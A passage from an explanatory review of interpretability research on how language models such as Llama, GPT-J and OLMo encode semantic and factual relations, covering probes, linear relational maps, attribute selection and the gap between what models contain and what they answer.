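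e_vᵀ W e_w = e_wᵀ Wᵀ e_v

If W equals its transpose, the right-hand side is the score for the original order. A symmetric matrix therefore suits opposites and synonyms, but part-of needs an asymmetric one. Kim and colleagues found that transposing a relation's matrix gives the inverse relation, which follows from the same equation.

A transformer's attention heads also compare tokens with a bilinear formula, and *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) points out that the formula's matrix need not be symmetric. A transformer can therefore compare two words in a directed way once both are in its input, although this doesn't show that it does so for the part-of relation.

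In the two-dimensional example, the asymmetric matrix multiplies how part-like the first word is by how whole-like the second is. If the vector for "house" were also (1, 3), the probe would give just as high a score to a wheel being part of a house. Although a bilinear probe can compare two words, it can also get some pairs right from the properties of each word alone.

### Words taken from separate sentences

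Cao and colleagues (2026) used a bilinear probe to study relation geometry, with unusually strict precautions. They took nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word. Each noun's vector came from the final layer of the model as it processed the noun's sentence. The probe classified each pair of nouns as having one of six relations or as unrelated.

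Cao and colleagues kept test words out of training and also dropped every pair whose words shared a sentence, because co-occurrence might give the probe a shortcut. No pair appeared in both orders, so the probe never saw an explicit example of a reversed relation. They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. For the broader term of a word, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.49, and subtracting the random-vector score of 0.24 left a controlled score of 0.25.

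The table gives controlled scores for Llama and for fastText, a set of static word vectors. The direction score counts a pair only if the probe predicts the right relation in one order and the right inverse in the other. For synonyms and opposites, the probe must predict the same relation in both orders.

| What the second word is to the first | Relation, fastText | Relation, Llama | Direction, fastText | Direction, Llama |
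|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader term | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Narrower term | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Whole | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Part | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Opposite | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.46 | | |

The other two models, ModernBERT and the diffusion model LLaDA, scored below 0.25 on every relation. All the models were better at recognising unrelated words than at identifying any particular relation, as one would expect if their vectors mostly recorded which words belong together.

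The direction scores are harder to interpret because a pair also fails if the probe misses the relation. Before the subtraction, the probe on Llama got 25% of pairs with a broader term right in both orders. If its success rate in the original order was near its F1 score of 0.49, it was also right about the reversed order for about half of the pairs it recognised. Poor recognition would then explain much of the low direction score.

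Cao and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained only on direct kind-of links, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, could detect indirect ones, such as robin to animal. Llama's controlled score stayed above 0.10 for links of two to six steps and fell below zero at nine. A robin is an animal as surely as it is a bird, so the kind-of relation doesn't weaken with distance, but similarity does. In one of their examples, sentences about a gym and a building both describe a physical place, while a sentence about "objects" has little in common with either. The decline suggests that the probe relied partly on shared contexts.

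To find out where the information came from, Cao and colleagues removed either the word or its context from the vectors and trained new probes. For Llama, the word mattered more. The score for broader terms fell by an average of 0.17 without the word and 0.06 without the correct context. For ModernBERT, the context mattered more. The score fell by 0.15 without the correct context and 0.11 without the word. However, removing the word was harsher for Llama. In the models that read in both directions, the researchers hid the word and kept the text on both sides, while in Llama they used the state of the preceding token, which contains nothing from the text after the word. The test words were new to the probe, so it can't have relied on memorizing them. It must have used something more general in Llama's state for a word, perhaps how broad the word's meaning is.

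### Both words in one prompt

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, obtained far higher scores from the same Llama model. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, along with 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put both words into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They averaged the hidden states over the whole sentence and trained a linear probe at every layer. No word occurred in both training and test. These are the accuracies at the best layer for each relation:

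| Relation | Pythia (70 million parameters) | GPT-2 (124 million) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Narrower term | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Broader term | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Guessing would give a score of 0.20. The probe separated synonyms from opposites even though, in the later layers of all three models, the vectors for two synonyms were about as close together as those for two opposites. Similarity alone therefore can't explain the scores, and the hidden states must contain information about the type of relation that a measure of shared contexts would miss.

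To test direction, Diera and Scherp reversed the kind-of pairs and swapped their labels. Accuracy in Llama fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on pairs originally labelled as having a broader term, and from 0.89 to 0.65 on those labelled as having a narrower term. Accuracy on unrelated pairs stayed at 0.91. They conclude that models encode broader terms more robustly than narrower ones. But after the reversal, the correct label for the second group was "broader term", so the drop of 0.24 could equally mean that the probe had trouble recognising broader terms in unfamiliar pairs.

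Even so, these results are much better than a model that could not distinguish direction would achieve. If both figures for a group came from the same layer, at least 69% of pairs in the first group (0.88 + 0.81 − 1) and 54% in the second (0.89 + 0.65 − 1) were right in both orders. The comparable figure in Cao and colleagues' study was 25% before they subtracted the random score.

The probe's accuracy depended somewhat on wording. When Diera and Scherp tested it on "A occurs with B", a sentence it hadn't been trained on, its average accuracy across Llama's layers fell by 25 percentage points. When they tested it on the two words alone, the average fell by 17 points. Accuracy at the best layer fell less.

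### Why the scores differ so much

The most important difference is probably whether the model processed the two words together. In Diera and Scherp's prompts, the second word's hidden state can draw on the first, so the model may work out how they are related before the probe reads anything. Cao and colleagues' vectors come from separate sentences, so Llama computed its state for "wheel" with no information about which word the researchers would pair it with. Their probe had to do all the comparing, and could succeed only if the relation was already present in the positions of two independently computed vectors.

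A model might represent a relation whenever one of the two words appears, or compute it only when both are present. Similarly, a person who can say how a robin and a bird are related need not have the answer in mind whenever someone mentions a robin. The combined prompt is the more relevant test of whether a model represents part-of while it writes "a wheel is part of a car", though Diera and Scherp didn't include part-of.

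The amount of training data matters too. Each matrix in Cao and colleagues' probe for Llama has nearly 17 million entries (4,096 × 4,096). Cao and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of examples in context for most relations, but these came from only 353 pairs of senses for wholes and 137 for opposites. Diera and Scherp trained a much smaller probe on about 800 pairs of opposites. Subtracting the score for random vectors removes the benefit of guessing common labels, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of distinct pairs. That shortage might also explain why fastText, whose vectors have only 300 numbers, beat Llama at keeping opposites consistent. Another explanation, from Cao and colleagues, is that opposites depend especially on the identity of the words, which static vectors capture particularly well.

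Some of Diera and Scherp's choices made their task easier. They used equal numbers of pairs for each relation and reported results from whichever of Llama's 32 layers scored best on the test data. Cao and colleagues had very unequal classes and took their main scores from the final layer, where the hidden states of a model like Llama mostly serve to predict the next token. Cao and colleagues also used only nouns, while Diera and Scherp included adjectives, which have opposites in WordNet but no broader terms. A probe that recognised an adjective could therefore rule out the kind-of relation without comparing the two words. Many of WordNet's opposites also share a stem, like "happy" and "unhappy", and Diera and Scherp's filters would not have removed them. The 0.98 score for opposites may therefore partly reflect part of speech and spelling.

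The low scores in one study are thus compatible with the high scores in the other. Llama's vectors for isolated words seem to contain little information about how those words relate to others, while its states for a sentence containing both words contain a good deal about the relation and at least some information about its direction. Applying Cao and colleagues' controls to pairs that share a prompt would show how much of the second result holds under them.

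### Changing the probe's answer

A probe's high score doesn't show that the model uses the property it predicts. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where one property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' hidden states.

Diera and Scherp also used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained a probe on these features and selected the ones with the largest weights for each relation (256 of 32,768 in Llama). They then added a relation's features to the states for unrelated words, or removed them from the states for related words, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

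| Relation | Net share moved to the relation when features were added | Share of all pairs that lost the correct label when features were removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 79% | 62% |
| Narrower term | 75% | 41% |
| Broader term | 69% | 35% |
| Synonyms | 66% | 24% |

The same intervention barely affected the probe for GPT-2, and randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect of the selected ones. But a linear probe's score is just a weighted sum:

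score = b + Σ weight × feature

If a feature grows by 1, the probe's score changes by that feature's weight. Diera and Scherp selected features for their large weights, so those features were bound to affect the score more than most others. The experiment shows that a fairly small set of features carries much of the information the probe uses, but it doesn't show that Llama uses the same features.

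Diera and Scherp state that they measured effects on the probe and did not test whether the model's own output changed. In Harding's terms, they have evidence of information but not of use. Function vectors do provide evidence of use, since adding one changes what the model writes. A next experiment could add the "narrower term" features while Llama completes a sentence about dogs and check whether it writes "beagle" instead of "animal".

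### Directions for parts of particular things

None of these probes settles whether a model has one representation of part-of or many. Proietti and Lenci looked for a single direction in the vectors that Llama 2 uses to read tokens in and to write them out. These lie at the two ends of the model, so they are not hidden states and contain nothing about the surrounding sentence. If part-of had a general direction, the step from "car" to "wheel" should point roughly the same way as the step from "bird" to "wing". The direction is the average of those steps:

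d = average of (vector for the part − vector for the whole)

Proietti and Lenci compared each pair with a direction computed from the other pairs, using the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way. Between 69% and 73% of the pairs from ConceptNet and the psychological study had positive dot products, but only 10% to 14% exceeded the highest value among random pairs. The share of positive values was somewhat higher, at 80% or 81%, for parts that Llama 2 had listed itself.

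Proietti and Lenci found much clearer directions within four classes: vehicles, mammals, birds and buildings. Pairs averaged between 32 and 44 against the direction for their own class, and between −2 and 9 against the direction for another class. The four directions were nearly at right angles to each other. They conclude that these vectors encode the parts of particular kinds of things rather than a general part-of relation.

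The evidence for class-specific relations may be weaker than it looks. The 51 vehicle pairs involved only seven vehicles, so the average repeatedly includes "car" or something like it. The direction for vehicles therefore points away from vehicles in general. The step from "car" to "banana" would also point away from vehicles, and might match this direction quite well although a banana is not part of a car. Ravichander and colleagues found similar leakage with familiar broad terms. Random pairs don't control for this problem because few contain a vehicle. A better control would pair the same vehicles with things that aren't parts of them. Proietti and Lenci themselves think the pattern comes largely from similarity between the wholes.

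The missing general direction doesn't rule out a general relation either. Comparing a step with d amounts to

d · (part − whole) = d · part − d · whole

This again scores each word separately and adds the results, so even a perfect direction couldn't establish that wheels go with cars and bark with trees. Detecting a relation that depends on both vectors jointly requires something like the bilinear matrix. Kim and colleagues fitted three kinds of probe to each layer of the models they had trained on invented families: a fixed offset, a linear map from subject to object, and a bilinear matrix. In the model that could reverse facts, the bilinear probe's precision rose sharply in layers 6 to 9. The model was small and the facts were about named people, but the result shows that a language model can learn to store relations in a form that a search for a single direction is not designed to find.

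## What linear maps from subject to object decode

A linear map takes only the subject and produces the object, whereas a bilinear probe scores a given pair of words. For the relation capital-of, a single matrix should turn "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo". Researchers have found such maps in language models for many relations, mostly between named entities. They disagree about whether such a map captures the relation itself or something less specific, such as a way to read off whichever city a country's hidden state already contains.

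### From offsets to matrices

The idea goes back to static word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on these vectors could answer analogy questions:

vector(king) − vector(man) + vector(woman) ≈ vector(queen)

These fixed offsets worked only for some relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) summarises later tests in which offsets did better on inflections such as tense than on word formation, and better on encyclopaedic facts than on relations between word meanings.

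Offsets also have a mathematical limit. If adding v to "Paris" and adding v to "Lyon" both gave exactly "France", the vectors for Paris and Lyon would have to be identical. An offset therefore can't exactly represent a relation in which many subjects share an object. A matrix can, because it can discard whatever distinguishes the two cities. In 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, in which every concept is a vector and every relation r is a matrix:

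o ≈ W_r s

They designed their system to learn vectors and matrices of this kind. Language models aren't designed that way, so if one matrix can reproduce how a model maps subjects to objects for a relation, the model's training must have produced that structure.

### Deriving the map from the model

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looks for linear maps from subject to object in GPT-J and two other models. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", s is the hidden state of the subject's last token at a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The remaining layers compute o from s by a complicated function F.

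Close to any one point, a smooth curve looks like a straight line, and its slope there shows how fast the output changes. For a function that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others, the equivalent of the slope is the Jacobian, a table with an entry for every pair of input and output numbers. Each entry gives the rate at which that output changes when that input changes slightly. Near a known subject s₀ with Jacobian J,

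F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + b, where b = F(s₀) − Js₀

If hidden states were single numbers, and a subject at 2 gave an output of 5 with a slope of 0.5, then b would be 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. The approximation for a subject at 4 would be 0.5 × 4 + 4 = 6.

Hernandez and colleagues averaged J and b over eight subjects of the same relation and called the averaged Jacobian W. It underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, by a factor of between 2.5 and 4.3 in the four relations they checked, so they multiplied it by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J). The result is the linear relational embedding, or LRE:

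o ≈ βWs + b

An LRE isn't trained, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the relation from labelled examples. It is scored by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which it gives the same first token as the model. Hernandez and colleagues measured faithfulness only on facts the model got right.

### Forty-seven relations

Of the 47 relations tested, 26 were factual, such as a person's instrument or a company's headquarters, and the rest covered common sense, word forms and biases such as the assumed gender of an occupation. For 48% of the relations, the LRE matched GPT-J on most subjects. It was right about 93% of the time for superlatives, 84% for capitals, 78% for athletes' sports and 41% for occupations. A plain offset and a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples both did worse in all four categories.

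No linear method exceeded 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. The methods tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are so many possible answers. The LRE's answers also differed from GPT-J's when matching tasks with the tools that do them, a relation close to the inverse of used-for. None of the 47 relations linked parts to wholes, such as wheels to cars.

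To test whether the model uses what the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran it backwards. Changing "trumpet" to "guitar" requires changing the subject's state by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o′ is the final state for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens. (They used an approximate inverse, because small errors in W can overwhelm an exact one.) After this edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Averaged over the relations, about 81% of such edits succeeded. The subject's state therefore contains information that the model uses in the way the map predicts. But the edit makes Miles Davis resemble Cat Stevens and leaves "plays the instrument" alone, so it is better evidence about the subject than about the relation.

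Xia and Kalita tested the matrix with and without the constant b on an established set of analogy questions. On 14 relations between word forms, such as "child" and "children", the matrix alone matched GPT-J 90% of the time, and adding b raised this to 95%. On relations involving meaning or facts, the matrix alone scored 40% and the full map 61%. Since b is the same for every subject, the map works for those relations partly by moving every subject towards the same region, perhaps that of colours or countries.

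### Changing the wording

A map that captures a relation should still work when the relation is worded differently. Hernandez and colleagues derived LREs for capitals from four different phrasings, and average faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87%. For occupations, it stayed between 41% and 46%.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in a different setting. They asked about whole sentences, such as what tense a sentence is in or whether it is true, and trained a linear probe on the sentence's hidden state to reproduce the probabilities the model gave when it also saw the question. Whether the possible answers were "true" and "false", "valid" and "invalid" or "yes" and "no" made little difference in Llama-3.1-8B but a substantial difference in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, especially in the early layers. Asking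 in Spanish or Italian which language a sentence was in lowered the probe's score for Gemma by 12.5 points on average.

Valer and colleagues also tried the LRE on these questions. It performed nearly as well as their probe only on truth, and it missed the linear structure that the probe found for tense. Another linear map may therefore work where the LRE scores poorly. For chief executives, however, the alternatives that Hernandez and colleagues tried also failed.

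### Linearity and frequency

One possible explanation for the spread between relations is how often the facts appear in the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training data of two OLMo models, whose developers publish that data in order. They judged each relation's LRE by how often edits like the one for Miles Davis succeeded. This success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence frequency, as mentioned earlier, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone.

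Edits seemed to become reliable once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together often enough. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time above an average of about 1,000 co-occurrences. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It didn't matter how early in training a relation reached the threshold. A model can also recall a relation accurately without representing it linearly. The larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time, and stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

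Co-occurrence again predicts what researchers find inside the model, which seems to favour the approximation view. But if a model stored frequent pairs as separate associations, we would not expect one matrix derived from eight of them to work for the others. The special role of co-occurrence is also less certain than the 0.82 suggests. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, counted documents for a newer OLMo model and compared the counts with faithfulness instead of with successful edits. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with object frequency alone.

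### Maps that extract broad properties

If an LRE captures one particular relation, it should fail on the subjects of another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to every other relation's subjects. They scored the maps against the correct object rather than the model's own answer, so their figures measure accuracy, not faithfulness as defined above.

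Among the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on the subjects of their own relation, but some were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait each scored around 65% on all three relations, and the occupation map beat the trait map on the trait relation. Some overlaps were due to spelling. For example, the map for a word's first letter also produced superlatives, probably because "biggest" and "big" can begin with the same token.

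Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. Maps that give a country as the answer, such as the country where a landmark stands or where a language is spoken, worked on each other's subjects. So did maps that give the opposites of different kinds of words. Maps for relations with no property in common scored zero on each other's subjects. Relations involving age did not form a group as expected, and those involving gender split into one group for roles and another for people's names. They conclude that the maps are "property extractors" that find a property of the subject, such as its country or gender, whatever the relation.

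Christ and colleagues also compressed the 47 maps for GPT-J, matrices with about 788 million entries in total, into a tensor network that builds them all from a few small shared tables. The network needed fewer than a million parameters and scored higher than the original maps, which averaged 41%. The comparison favors the network, because the researchers trained it on the correct answers and scored it on the same facts, while each original map came from eight examples. On held-out facts, the network matched or beat a baseline of always guessing the most common answer in only 34 of the 47 relations.

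A network that has learned how relations are organised should also be able to produce the map for a relation it has never seen. With the 79 relations, this worked only when the new relation was so close to a familiar one that their maps were interchangeable. It worked 96% of the time with arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", where the objects are numbers and so have a regular order, unlike capitals or chief executives.

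However, the evidence for property extractors is incomplete because most landmarks are associated with only one country. A map for "the country this landmark is in" and a map for "the country associated with this thing" would therefore give the same answer. Telling them apart requires subjects with two different answers of the same kind, such as Canada, whose capital is Ottawa and whose largest city is Toronto.

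### A readout that never sees the relation

Rohweder and colleagues ran that test after a more general one. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, LREs were 87.5% faithful for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They asked whether one could predict such differences from the subject alone, using a readout they call the entity lens. For the capital of Russia, it works as follows:

1. Put "Russia" into the neutral prompt "Russia is known for" and record its hidden state at layer 17, about halfway through the model.
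2. Do the same for eight other countries, and compute the Jacobian from each country's state to the final state.
3. Subtract each country's state from Russia's, multiply the difference by that country's Jacobian, and average the eight results.
4. Convert the average into a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
5. Find the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked for Russia's capital.

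In symbols, with sᵢ and Jᵢ for the other countries,

lens(Russia) = average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The subtraction removes what Russia shares with other countries and leaves associations such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". The prompt doesn't mention capitals, and the lens uses no country-capital pairs. Each relation's score depends on the median rank of the model's answers across all the relation's subjects, and the table gives these ranks approximately.

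| Relation | LRE faithfulness | Median rank of the answer in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| City's country | 89% | 3 |
| Country's capital | 87.5% | 7 |
| Person's native language | 92% | 50 |
| Landmark's continent | 92% | 270 |
| Person's university | 59% | 24,000 |
| Person's father | 7.5% | 5,000 |
| Company's chief executive | 5% | 32,000 |

The lens score and faithfulness ranked 28 relations in a similar order (Spearman correlation 0.74, where 1 means the same order). The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 with any one type of subject, such as people, left out. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that whether a relation looks linear depends largely on how readily the subject's state evokes the answer.

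The lens score can underestimate an LRE's faithfulness when a relation has few possible answers, because the LRE can be faithful even if the answer isn't prominent in the subject's state. Few people are known mainly for the university they attended, but "University" was the model's first token for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produced it would do well. The lens score overestimated faithfulness by 26 to 38 percentage points for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where nearly every subject has a different answer.

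The lens and the LRE both use Jacobians at the subject's position, so some of the agreement may come from the method. A simpler readout, which decodes the subject's state directly, predicted faithfulness better than the lens in GPT-J and one of the Qwen models, but much worse in OLMo. The lens was also sensitive to its prompt. In that Qwen model, adding a blank line before the sentence raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. The lens is also not very informative about individual facts. Within a typical relation, the correlation between how highly the lens and the LRE ranked the answer was only 0.24. One reason is that the model often associated the subject's name with someone or something else. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for handling whistleblowing.

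### Exchanging the parts of two maps

To see which part of an LRE specifies the relation, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant b from one relation's LRE with the term βWs from another's. They first did this for a country's capital and its largest city, using 22 countries where the two differ and the model had named both correctly. They did likewise for the sport and position of 24 athletes. The table shows how often the result was the correct answer for the relation that supplied b.

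| Source of the constant | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Subject term from the neutral prompt | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (of 22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (of 22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (of 24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (of 24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant for capitals and the subject term for largest cities, the map still produced 12 capitals. So the subject term supplies information about Canada that is useful for either relation, and the constant determines whether the map gives the capital or the largest city. This qualifies the conclusion that LREs only extract properties. Their matrices may do only that, but a complete map can distinguish two relations whose answers are both cities. The numbers are small, though, and even the unaltered maps failed on 10 of the 22 countries. Some of those errors, such as Paris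 for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland, look like plain association.

### Stored attributes and selection

These results fit an account in which a model first fills in many of a subject's attributes and then uses the relation to select one. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard picture of recall is that information about the subject accumulates at its last token, information about the relation passes to later tokens, and attention retrieves the object.

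Hernandez and colleagues found that their LREs worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, so the answer must have been available before any relation was mentioned. It could be available even when the model wrote something else. They told GPT-J twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence a third time. On prompts of this kind, the model gave the true answer 2% of the time, while the LRE applied to the last mention of the subject gave it 54% of the time.

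Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out how such storage could function in a transformer with one layer. The vector for a person is a sum of that person's attributes:

vector(person) ≈ birthplace part + occupation part + language part

A small network then keeps the part of the subject's vector needed for the relation and suppresses the others. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. This mechanism also explains why a linear map can work, since picking one part out of a sum is a linear operation once the relation is fixed. When the researchers trained small models on random facts, the models learned solutions of this kind. The researchers then froze the selecting network and gave the subjects new vectors built from entirely different facts. The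 network retrieved those facts without further training, which a look-up table could not have done.

The evidence for selection in full-sized models comes from *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026), which copied hidden states between prompts in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the language of Japan and another for the capital of France. Copying the last token's state from the first prompt into the second, at the right middle layer, made the model answer "French". Across the four models, such transfers applied the new relation to the old subject 79% to 86% of the time and produced the other prompt's answer at most 11% of the time. The state thus carried something like "language of" without "Japan". The last token's state determined the subject only 10 to 16 layers after it determined the relation, although copying the state of the subject's own token changed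 the answer from the earliest layers.

A subject's attributes aren't always fixed before the model selects among them. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined facts that depend on a date. In four models, the date affected the answer partly by changing the subject's state to suit the year and partly by a separate route through the last token. Most questions involved both routes.

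Models can also apply a relation to a subject they have no facts about. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented subjects. Asked what country "Tedoso Hall" is in, a model answered the United States. Models invented an answer instead of declining more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. When models gave wrong answers about real subjects, the answers were also more often of the right kind, such as an actual country, for more linear relations. This would be expected if the relation determines the kind of answer and the subject determines the specific one. But a plausible country is also easier to guess than a plausible chief executive, and Lu and colleagues could only partly control for that.

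### Whether selection amounts to a relation

A paper file on each country, with an entry marked "capital", would ordinarily count as recording which cities are capitals of which countries. A model that stores attributes and selects among them has something similar, and Agarwal's result goes some way towards meeting the stricter criteria for representation. The state that carries "language of" contains information about the relation and works with different subjects, and replacing it changes the answer in the predicted way. Presumably the model can also produce the wrong state for a question, which would be an error about the relation rather than about the subject, such as France.

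The first objection is that the state may specify only the kind of answer, rather than the relation. Languages and capitals are different kinds of answer, so "give a language" would have produced the same output as "give the language of this country". Only the exchange between capitals and largest cities required more than that, because both answers are cities, and that exchange used constants that researchers had computed from prompts naming the relation.

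Direction is a further problem. An entry for Paris in the file on France does not put France in the file on Paris, so stored attributes would lead one to expect reversal failure. The formula for the LRE makes this more precise. Its score for a possible answer, whose output vector is d, is

score = dᵀ(βWs + b)

Apart from the constant, this is a bilinear score like the one in Kim and colleagues' small models. But transposing W would give the inverse relation only if the model used matching vectors for Paris as an answer and as a subject, and Wang and Sun doubt that it does.

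There is less evidence for lexical relations. Agarwal's prompts included opposites and plurals but no parts and wholes, and the search for a part-of direction described earlier found mostly separate directions for vehicles, birds and buildings. Among facts about people, the most informative comparison would be between fathers and mothers, because both are people and the kind of answer would not distinguish the two relations. The data that Rohweder and colleagues used include both parents for 748 people, but the LREs for both relations almost never produced the right name, so exchanging the LREs could not provide a useful test.

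## What the failures show about internal representation

Wrong answers are the main evidence against the view that models represent relations. The argument has three steps:

1. A model that represented a directed relation would answer questions about it correctly in both orders.
2. Models often answer correctly in one order and wrongly in the other.
3. Therefore, they do not represent the relation.

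The second premise is true only of particular pairs. GPT-4 got both orders right for about two thirds of the part-whole pairs from ConceptNet, so its errors on the rest can't show that it lacked the relation altogether. Many of the failures also come from models released in 2023 or earlier, or from newer ones that had to answer immediately. The first premise is weaker, because it holds only if a model that represents a relation uses it in every task that requires it.

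### Asking a model and measuring it

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is missing" usually knows that the verb should agree with "keys".

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) applies this distinction to models. One way to test a model's grasp of subject-verb agreement is to compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Another is to quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. The second method requires the model both to have the right probabilities and to report them, which is a separate skill.

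The study compared two ways of testing a model, asking it a question and directly measuring the probabilities it assigns to words, in three versions of Flan-T5 and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings (for example, whether an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judge whether a sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Models that beat chance did better when they saw two sentences side by side than when they judged each alone.

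Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on prompted questions is not conclusive evidence that it lacks a linguistic generalisation. Yes-or-no questions about part-of put the model at a disadvantage because it has to judge one sentence at a time. But comparing sentence probabilities instead removes only some of the failures. Llama 2 still gave a higher probability to the sentence with part and whole swapped for about a quarter of part-whole pairs.

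The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. As Hu and Levy present his argument, a person given more time can correct a slip, but a model's output depends only on its weights and the text before it, so its errors reflect its competence. This argument has become less convincing now that models can reason before they answer, because the same weights can then produce a different answer, as GPT-4's did when it reasoned about reversed definitions of "has part".

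Models can also contain factual information that never appears in their answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts knowledge as hidden if some function of a model's internal states ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In three models, the internal method found more knowledge than any external one, with an average relative gap of 40%. In Harding's terms, this is evidence that the models contain the information, not that they use it, but it still makes the first premise doubtful.

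### Producing an answer and recognising one

GPT-4 could list the parts of an object and then fail to handle the same parts in both orders. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that such gaps are typical of generative models. Its hypothesis is a comparison with people:

if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

Here g is how well someone produces responses to a task, u is how well they choose between responses or answer questions about them, and ε is a margin. A person who wrote as well as the model would therefore understand the material noticeably better. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at producing responses but did worse at choosing the correct one. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one. (For questions about a model's own text, the researchers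 assumed that people would do well on theirs and did not test it.)

The gap can reverse for facts about named entities. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the fact before they lost the ability to confirm it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores, where the gap depended on how much had been written about the subject.

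Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any text denying the old fact. Something similar may happen with part-of, since hardly anyone writes that a car is not part of a wheel. This would explain how a model can state the relation correctly and still accept the swapped sentence. It doesn't fully excuse the error, because a person who understands "part of" can reject that sentence without ever having read that it is false.

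Reasoning models have this problem too. According to *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), they can produce good reasoning and still fail badly at evaluating it, often because they work out their own answer instead of checking the steps. In the paper's experiments, replacing the internal states for an argument's final answer often flipped the models' verdicts on the argument.

### Knowing the lengths of two rivers

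The most direct evidence against the first premise comes from cases where a model has the facts it needs but answers as if it didn't. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. "Longer than" is a directed relation, and the study presented every pair in both orders. It also asked for each river's length separately. The questions covered ten attributes, including building height and city population.

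Comparing the lengths and other figures that the models gave would have produced more correct answers than the models' own comparisons did. Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave more accurate figures than some much larger models but made less accurate comparisons.

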